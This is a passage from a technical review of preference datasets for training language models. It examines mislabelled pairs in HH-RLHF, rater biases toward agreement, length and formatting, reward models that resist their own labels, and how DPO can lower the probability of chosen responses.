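Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the highest margins or those with the lowest. The high-margin reversals left most of the signal intact, while the low-margin reversals nearly destroyed it in both networks. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after the low-margin reversals, compared with 23% after the high-margin ones. Wu concludes that mislabeling ambiguous pairs does far more damage than mislabeling clear ones.

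This finding is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. Reversing a pair with a true preference of 55% changes its ideal margin by 0.4, from 0.2 to −0.2, while reversing one with a preference of 95% changes it by 5.9. Wu suggests that close calls drive most of what a reward model learns, and the gradient on a pair is indeed larger at a margin of 0 than at 3. But a clear pair with a reversed label starts at a margin of −3, where the gradient is 0.95, larger than at either 0 or 3. The finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

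It also seems to conflict with an earlier experiment on the same data. In January 2024, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University sorted HH-RLHF's training pairs by the average margin from their ten reward models and cut them into ten equal slices of about 16,000 pairs. They trained a new reward model on each slice alone:

| Slices, from lowest margin to highest | Average margin | Accuracy of models trained on one slice |
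|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below 0 | Worse than guessing |
| 20–40% | About 0 | About 50% |
| 40–90% | Above 0 | Clearly better than guessing |
| Highest 10% | Far above 0 | Good, but not the best |

When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the two lowest slices and trained models on them again, the models ranked the validation pairs much better. The researchers conclude that the original labels were mostly incorrect and that even incorrect preferences contain useful information.

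Different sorting methods could explain part of the conflict. The lowest slices here consist of pairs where the ten models favoured the *rejected* response. Wu calls the low-margin pairs ambiguous, which suggests margins close to zero in either direction. But reversing such pairs should have done little harm, so the difference in sorting doesn't fully explain Wu's result.

The slice experiment is also partly circular. Suppose no labels are mistakes and workers prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The ten reward models would learn to favour length, so the other 40% of pairs would have negative margins and end up in the lowest slices. A new model trained only on those pairs would learn to favour short answers and would match 40% of the validation labels. Reversing the pairs' labels before training would raise this to 60%. This would match the pattern Wang and colleagues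 found, even though the reversed pairs recorded a minority preference, not mistakes.

GPT-4's labels contradicted most of the original labels in the lowest-margin group, which is better evidence that many of these pairs are mislabelled. A shared bias toward longer responses could explain some of that disagreement, but probably not this much.

The slice with the highest margins had a different problem. In one typical pair, a user asks for the singer Demi Lovato's home address. The chosen response begins "No" and calls the request illegal and unethical, while the rejected one begins "Yes" and gives an address. The average margin was 9.16. A model trained only on such pairs quickly reduced its training loss to nearly zero, but its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues think that it learned surface patterns. A rule that favours "No" over "Yes" would rank this pair correctly but be useless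 for comparing two recipes. A reward model therefore needs pairs with less obvious differences as well as clear ones.

### Agreement with the user

Random errors matter less as a dataset grows, but shared tastes do not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such tastes in 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 traits, such as being more truthful or less assertive. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each trait affected a response's chance of being chosen.

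Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether a response was chosen, though not always the strongest. No single trait changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, so the labels favor both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

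Sharma and colleagues tested this situation on 266 common misconceptions, using Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, which had trained partly on the same data. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but it lost on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing answers were unusually strong because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The figures therefore don't measure how often the reward model would favour such answers in ordinary use.

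The 23 traits together predicted 71.3% of labels held out from the regression. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. The comparison suggests that a short list of general traits accounts for most of what anyone can predict about these labels. It doesn't show that the large model learned nothing deeper, because the traits include truthfulness, which GPT-4 needed a good understanding of the responses to judge.

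### Length, formatting, refusal and tone

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured more visible traits in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, decided which response in each pair had more of a given trait. The researchers then combined how often the trait separated the responses with how well it predicted the vote:

$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

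Here relevance is the share of pairs in which one response clearly has more of the trait, and $a$ is the share of those in which that response won. For example, if formatting differed in half of the pairs and the more structured response won 67% of those, the strength would be $0.34 \times 0.5 = 0.17$. Structured formatting's actual strength was also 0.17, the highest of any trait on the site. Verbosity came next at 0.16, ahead of factual correctness (0.11), giving more examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Voters tended to reject refusals (−0.05) and responses that were concise (−0.09), evasive in tone (−0.07) or open about their limitations (−0.05).

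In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between paired responses without a preset list of traits. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers. They then converted each response to a numerical summary of its meaning and subtracted one summary from the other in each pair. A small network called a sparse autoencoder broke these differences down into 32 recurring patterns per dataset, with about four active in any one pair. GPT-5 described each pattern in words, and a second model checked the descriptions against new pairs. The researchers also adjusted the results for length.

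| Dataset | Trait of a response | Effect on win rate, in points | Share of pairs with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice at once instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
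| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 | 20% |
| SHP (Reddit) | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |
| SHP (Reddit) | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

An effect of −31 points means that a response with the trait wins about 35% of the time and its opponent about 65%. The two studies agree well on refusals. Multiplying Movva and colleagues' effect by the share of pairs gives $-0.31 \times 0.16 \approx -0.05$, the same strength that Findeis and colleagues found. This strength is close to zero only because refusals are uncommon. For formatting, the same calculation gives 0.09, about half of the 0.17 in *Feedback Forensics*. Length probably explains much of the difference, since responses with headings and lists are usually longer and only Movva and colleagues adjusted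 for length.

The direction of a preference also depends on the dataset. Jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's workers tended to reject compliance with dangerous requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured it over refusal. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored 8.9% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The rejected side of the Arena data therefore includes many refusals that a developer would want a model to produce. When datasets are mixed, opposing preferences like these can partly cancel out, or a larger dataset can outweigh a smaller one.

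AI judges reward some of these traits more than people do. In MultiPref, where experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs, the strength of verbosity was 0.30–0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Formatting, bold text and formal language followed the same order. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules. Greater attention to content is a more plausible explanation for the experts' lower figures than carelessness, though random mistakes would also lower the strength of every trait.

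Both studies measured only correlations, and longer answers often contain more information, so the results don't prove that voters care about length or headings for their own sake. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they want with what they reward. The 1,396 participants in PRISM had rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality and helpfulness, before scoring responses from 21 language models. The survey had not mentioned length, formatting or refusal language, but among answers to the same prompt, these were at least as closely related to the scores as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

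The crude text-based measures could explain this result. Participants who valued a quality highly favoured models that other people had rated well for it, so their choices partly reflected their stated priorities. They may have used length as a rough sign of an informative answer. A reward model trained on their choices would have access to both length and information, and length is far simpler to learn.

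### How a weak preference becomes part of the reward

Such traits have the most influence in close pairs. Suppose a reward model gives each answer a quality score and adds a bonus $b$ to the longer one. In a pair of equally good answers, the quality scores cancel, and the model gives the longer answer a $\sigma(b)$ chance of winning. If workers choose the longer answer in 60% of these pairs, the loss on them is smallest at $b = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41$.

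The model then applies the bonus everywhere. The table shows what happens when the better answer is also the shorter one:

| Quality advantage of the shorter answer | Chance of winning on quality alone | Chance of winning against the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 64% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 86% |

The bonus reverses the ranking when the difference in quality is small and has little effect when the difference is large. In a dataset where most pairs are close in quality, even a small bonus can therefore determine a large share of the model's rankings.

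Length is also easier for a reward model to learn than quality, because it works the same way in every conversation. If longer answers win 60% of 10,000 close pairs, they have 2,000 more wins than losses, and that whole surplus raises the same bonus for length. The qualities that make one answer about San Diego better than another have almost no bearing on a question about laundry, so the model has far fewer examples of each to learn from.

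This may explain why the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as Wu reversed up to 30% of the labels. Reversing labels weakens every pattern in the data, but a pattern found in thousands of pairs remains easier to learn than one found in a few. At 50%, the scores were so compressed that this correlation fell back to 0.15, but the *rank* correlation reached its highest value, 0.39. Reversing half the labels makes them random, so the model could not have learned a preference for length from them. The high rank correlation probably reflects how the original network represents long and short texts.

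Reward models can also learn to score traits that had nothing to do with why people chose a response. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the drop. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could easily learn to penalise sustainability itself, and then give a low score to a good answer to a question about it.

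A reward model trained on HH-RLHF could similarly learn to penalise all uncertainty, even when it is justified. The dataset's workers often rejected uncertain answers and clarifying questions, perhaps because the assistant could have simply answered.

Developers can use the same traits to predict labels more accurately. Oprea and Bâra found that ten language models, trained on the text of HH-RLHF alone, all scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Adding four simple measurements (length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84, although a model that predicts the labels better does not necessarily judge the responses better. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, and the gain came from combinations. This makes sense because a refusal often deserves to win in the harmless part of the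 dataset and to lose in the helpful part.

### When a reward model favours the rejected response

Reward models don't absorb every label. Revel and colleagues found that OpenAssistant's reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of HH-RLHF's training pairs, even though it had trained on those very labels. They call this "alignment resistance". They also checked the rankings of the earlier version, and compared both with GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness:

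| Higher-scoring response before training on HH-RLHF | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Chosen | 48% | 86% |
| Rejected | Chosen | 26% | 74% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 18% | 34% |
| Chosen | Rejected | 8% | 47% |

The agreement rates must exclude the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels, because overall agreement could not otherwise exceed 27%. When the labels differed, they usually favoured the same response as the reward model, whether or not the worker had chosen it. If differences were equally common in all four groups, GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model both favoured the rejected response in about 4% of all pairs. That is close to the 4.6% of pairs that eight reward models and human relabellers judged to be reversed, but the methods differ enough that the match could be a coincidence.

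Resistance was more likely when the rejected response had good qualities, such as being harmless or eloquent, or when the chosen one was sexually explicit or manipulative. This suggests that the model had learned a general idea of a good response from most of the pairs and applied it even where the label contradicted it. Such resistance is useful when the label is wrong but less useful when the worker noticed something real that the model missed, and Revel and colleagues could not separate the two cases. Their rule for determining GPT-4 Turbo's preference put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so some of its disagreements in the harmless part may only reflect different priorities.

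At least for ordinary amounts of training, the 26% figure is evidence against Pan and colleagues' argument that reward models tend to memorise the errors in noisy data. A model that had memorised its training labels would rank almost every training pair correctly. The greater danger is that reward models learn errors that follow a pattern, since they can do this without memorisation.

Revel and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that changed a trait directly. They had Mistral 7B reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. After the rewording, the share of pairs in which the chosen response scored higher fell from 74% to 71%. Of the traits they tracked, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the rejected response rose by 13%. The effect is small,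 and the rewording may have altered more than the tone, but this is better evidence than a correlation that reward models respond to tone as well as content.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with the labels on a test set. HH-RLHF's test labels come from the same workers as its training labels, and Song and colleagues confirmed contradictions in the test set that show it contains similar mistakes. When a test label is wrong, a model that scores the better response higher gets a lower accuracy.

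A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose again that 22% of pairs are true ties, and that 15% of test labels are reversed. The label is then right in the remaining 63%. A reward model that always recognised the better response would match those 63% and, by luck, half of the ties:

$$0.63 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.22 = 0.74$$

The maximum accuracy would be 79% if 10% of labels were reversed and 69% if 20% were. Anthropic's large reward model reached about 72%, and Wu's clean DeBERTa must have scored about 67%, since a 17.4-point drop reduced it to chance. These results look mediocre if the maximum is 100%, but much better if it is 74%.

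Faulty test labels also make models look more alike. If a model ranks a share $a$ of the pairs with a real difference correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the workers', its measured accuracy is

$$0.63\,a + 0.15\,(1-a) + 0.11 = 0.26 + 0.48\,a$$

Correctly ranking ten percentage points more of the pairs with a real difference raises the test result by only 4.8 points. By the same formula, DeBERTa's 67% corresponds to ranking about 86% of those pairs correctly.

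The ceiling applies only to a model that scores responses by quality. A model that has learned the workers' habits can exceed it by predicting their mistakes and their choices in tied pairs. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared ordinary reward models with versions trained to rely less on suspicious labels. The ordinary models did better on the original validation labels, but their results fluctuated on GPT-4's labels and on those where GPT-4 and the workers agreed. Selecting a model by its score on the original labels would therefore have favored the one that had fitted the noise.

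The problem extends beyond HH-RLHF. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions that strong models tend to get "wrong" in public tests, including tests for reward models. Of the questions its method flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer key, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. The paper also found that reward models are better at judging style than factual knowledge. Most reward models agreed with 38% of the wrong labels, but one leading model agreed with 78%. That model had probably trained on the test questions or been tuned too closely to that kind of test, and each wrong label it reproduced raised its score.

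## What policies learn from the rejected side

Unlike a reward model, which only has to rank the two responses in a pair, a policy has to write its own responses. The probabilities it gives to all possible responses add up to one, so when training makes a rejected response less likely, something else becomes more likely, and it may be a response that no annotator saw.

### The DPO gradient

The reference model never changes during DPO, so the margin $m$ depends on the parameters only through the policy's two log-probabilities:

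$$m = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The slope of the loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for one pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same expression, averaged over a dataset. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets pushes the chosen response's probability up and the second pushes the rejected response's probability down. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of both pushes.

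The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical. As with a reward model, it shrinks as the margin grows. The margin is relative to the reference model, so the weight depends on how far the policy has shifted toward the chosen response since the start, not on which response it now makes more likely. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected response 100 times the probability of the chosen one. The pair still starts with a weight of 0.5, the same as a pair already in the right order. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times \log 100 = 0.46$ by the time the two responses are equally likely under the policy, and the weight has fallen to 0.39.

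Nothing in the gradient depends on whether either response is good. Its effect on each kind of pair follows from the labels alone:

| Kind of pair | Pushed up | Pushed down | Weight as training goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good over bad | A good response | A bad one | Falls as the policy learns the difference |
| Both acceptable | A good response | Another good one | Stays near 0.5 if other pairs don't favour either |
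| Both bad | A bad response | A worse one | Falls as the policy learns the difference |
| Reversed label | The worse response | The better one | Rises above 0.5 if other pairs teach the opposite |
| Ambiguous | One judge's favourite | Another judge's favourite | Stays near 0.5 |

### How both probabilities can fall

The loss falls whenever the margin widens, even if the chosen response becomes less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, illustrate this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The two policies below are invented, with $\beta = 0.1$:

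| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Policy B | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

A developer would want Policy A. Policy B has a lower loss, although it produces the chosen response only a quarter as often as before and assigns 90% of its probability to responses outside the pair.

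Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the probability of chosen responses during successful training. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To test whether displacement requires a complicated dataset, they trained small open models on a single prompt at a time. In each prompt, the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

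| Model | Label | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "Sure" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "No" |

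When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability went to near-copies of the chosen word. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to words that meant the opposite.

The explanation lies in how a language model scores words. It turns the prompt into a vector $h$ and gives each possible next word $z$ the score $W_z \cdot h$, where $W_z$ is a vector belonging to that word. Training on "No" over "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the score of every word in the vocabulary in proportion to

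$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

Suppose that word vectors have just two numbers, one for how affirmative a word is and one for how emphatic. Let "Yes" be $(2, 0)$, "No" be $(-2, 0)$ and "Never" be $(-3, 1)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(1, -1)$. Moving $h$ in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +2, "No" by −2 and "Never" by −4. "No" has gained on "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" has gained most of all. What the two negative words share cancels out in the subtraction, and what remains is that "No" is slightly less negative. (Training also changes the word vectors themselves, which helps "No", so the real effect can go either way.)

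### Measuring the similarity of a pair

For responses of more than one word, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how much displacement a pair will cause. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the sum of the vectors $h$ that the model produces while reading the chosen response word by word, and $\mathbf{r}$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

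$$\text{CHES} = \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{r} - \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback's pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, but gained probability in the group with the lowest scores.

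Two simpler measures failed to predict this, including edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Pairs with nearly the same wording are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous. The CHES score also partly reflects length, not just similarity in the ordinary sense. Almost all the vectors point in broadly similar directions, so a long rejected response makes $\mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{r}$ large, and high-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

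### Training on pairs of refusals

The damage from displacement is most obvious when both responses are good refusals. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both were refusals, or neither was, the chosen response was the one a small reward model scored higher.

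The only goal was to increase refusals, and every label in the dataset was reasonable. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two non-refusals. In this experiment, then, pushing down the worse of two non-refusals did not make refusals more common, which matters to developers hoping to get more refusals by training on both-bad pairs.

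When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Most of the discarded pairs had two responses of the same type. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also raised the refusal rate, but by less.

HH-RLHF probably has less of this problem, because few of its pairs can contain two refusals. The risk is greater when a developer generates new pairs with a model that is already well behaved, since most of its answers will be acceptable. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in ordinary chat training, where many responses would be acceptable.

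### Does the quality of the rejected response matter?

Three papers from 2025 seem to give different answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that the chosen response largely determines the result. They first work out which policy minimises the DPO loss if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

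A response that appears equally often on both sides has a ratio of 1, so training pushes the policy neither toward nor away from it. Changing the rejected side makes little difference if it affects only responses that are rare on the chosen side, because their ratio is tiny either way. For example, replacing a terrible rejected answer with gibberish hardly alters which answers the policy should favour.

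To test this, Pan, Cai and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them from "best" to "worst" with a Skywork reward model. They then trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with no prior preference training, on different combinations of these responses. The last row is from a separate experiment that trained the model only to imitate the "best" responses.

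| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | MMLU (knowledge) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
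| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Imitating the best, no rejected responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

On the chat test, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. A smaller experiment with 4,603 prompts from the Open Assistant 2 conversation dataset found the same pattern, with gains of 5.7 and 1.3 points.

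The rejected response still mattered somewhat. On UltraFeedback, the scores for chat, knowledge and following instructions all fell at every step as the rejected response got better. Pan, Cai and colleagues see no steady trend in its effect, which is true of the Open Assistant prompts but not of these scores. The last row also suggests that the rejected side helps more with knowledge and TruthfulQA than with chat. Imitating the best responses produced nearly the whole gain in chat, but training on best over worst did 3.2 points better than imitation on knowledge and 5.1 points better on TruthfulQA.

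Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the gap between them, so a further experiment varied the two separately. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points in chat. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4. (The paper also reports gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap "with chosen quality held constant", but the chosen responses in those comparisons differed in quality too.)

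### When the rejected term dominates

Cho and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities themselves:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}$$

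When the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as steep for the rejected response as for the chosen one. If the rejected response drops to 0.01 and the chosen one stays at 0.4, it is 40 times as steep. The loss therefore seems to reward lowering the rejected response's probability more as that probability falls.

This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because training adjusts a language model's scores rather than its probabilities directly. The same change in score moves a small probability by less, which cancels the division. If each response had its own score, the gradient would push the chosen score up exactly as hard as it pushed the rejected one down. The stronger part, which policy B illustrates, is that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, so the loss doesn't guarantee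 that the chosen response will become more probable.

To see how DPO behaves in the long run, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, on about 600 UltraFeedback pairs, repeated 100 times. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, and the rejected one fell faster. Ordinary training goes through the data only once or a few times, so this extreme case doesn't show how far the probabilities usually fall.

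The proposed remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. The mixture can't reach zero, so pushing the rejected response down eventually stops lowering the loss. With an equal mixture, this raised scores on the instruction-following test IFEval from 25.3 to 27.2 for the 0.5B model and from 72.7 to 74.3 for a 7B model. Both gains are under two points and come from one run each on a 541-item test. The method looks promising, but these results don't establish that the rejected term was limiting DPO's performance.

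### Learning from pairs of weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when both responses are poor, also starting from Tulu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. No judge ranked them. The 3B model was about as good as the model being trained, and the 1.5B model was much worse.

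The trained model's average on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which has responses from far larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave an average of 63.0. Even pairs of responses from the 1.5B model (average score 45.8) and a 0.5B model (34.3) raised the average to 59.3.

A simpler experiment makes the mechanism clearer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained versions of it on responses with only two or three:

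| Training | Bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 over 3 | 6.1 |

In one example, the chosen responses had three headings and the rejected ones had two. Training the model to imitate the chosen responses moved it towards three headings, while DPO pushed it to 81, with almost every word a heading. It learned this entirely from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, since both had fewer headings than it was already writing. The example is also a warning that DPO can push a trait far beyond what the people choosing between responses wanted.

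Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, in which a student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student and the two teachers match the correct rule, with 1 for a perfect match. The useful part of the training signal is proportional to

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

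The signal is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student, but it shrinks as the student improves. A gap of 0.2 between the teachers gives a signal of 0.15 to a student at 0.5 but only 0.04 to one at 0.9. The proof requires the teachers' errors to have little in common with the student's, which usually holds when the rule has many dimensions. This assumption is less safe for preference data, where workers and models may share a bias toward long or agreeable answers.

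### How far the studies conflict

Pan, Cai and colleagues measured whether the quality of the rejected response affects test scores, while Cho and colleagues asked which response's probability changes most. These are mostly different questions, so pushing down the rejected response could cause most of the change in probability even if it mattered little which bad response was used.

There is a real conflict over whether the chosen responses set a ceiling. Pan, Cai and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Yet Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and the model that trained on its responses as the chosen side scored 36.1. The formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also allows this. Suppose that 30% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones are good, and that the reference model writes good responses half of the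 time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a good response change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.30/0.20}{0.70/0.80}\right)^{10} \approx 219$$

The ideal policy would write good responses 99.5% of the time, even though most of the chosen responses were bad. Real training stops far short of this, but in principle a policy can write better responses than the chosen ones.

Otherwise, the two sets of results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o rate samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as those of the model being trained, and hardly helped beyond that. Many of the responses in UltraFeedback come from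 2023 models that were probably weaker than Tulu-3-8B-SFT, so Pan, Cai and colleagues were mostly working in the range where the quality of the chosen responses still matters.

Two of the 21 combinations made the model worse than it was before training. Both paired chosen responses from the largest Qwen model (72B) with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model can write itself, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

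Another possible reason is that size is a poor guide to which of two similar models wrote the better answer, so many of these labels may have been close to random. Pan, Cai and colleagues' best-over-high pairs support this, because training on them helped even though both responses were strong, and a reward model had judged each response. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about pairs of two excellent responses, which common ways of building pairs from UltraFeedback can produce.

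The lesson is less encouraging for older datasets. The chosen responses in HH-RLHF come from 2022 models and are far worse than what a current model writes. Preference pairs can still teach a model something when the chosen responses are this weak, but Geng and colleagues found the smallest gains in that case.

### Reversed labels during training

In July 2026, Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on 160,490 HH-RLHF pairs for one epoch, saving 14 checkpoints to track what happens to faulty pairs during training. Gemini 3.1 Pro had judged the labels of 3,869 pairs faulty, and they compared these with a sample of 2,835 clean pairs. About a quarter of the faulty pairs were not clear reversals.

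After 100 of 1,254 training steps, the policy had nearly the same loss on both groups. The losses had separated by step 200, and the gap kept growing. The table shows the results at step 1,200. A negative implicit reward means a response has become less likely since training began.

| Pairs | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Average margin | Margin agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sample | −0.86 | −1.57 | +0.72 | 71% |
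| All flagged pairs, before Gemini's check | −1.06 | −1.31 | +0.24 | 56% |
| Judged faulty | −1.22 | −1.00 | −0.22 | 41% |

Although the policy was trained on the faulty labels, it learned the opposite of most of them. In those pairs, it lowered the probability of the worse response, which was labeled chosen, more than that of the better one. Training on other pairs evidently had a stronger effect than training on these. OpenAssistant's reward model similarly went against some of HH-RLHF's labels.

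The selection could exaggerate this, because Song and colleagues used a version of the same model to find the suspicious pairs. To check, they looked at 245 faulty pairs that Gemini found in random samples. The margin agreed with the label in 45% of them, still well below the rate for clean pairs.

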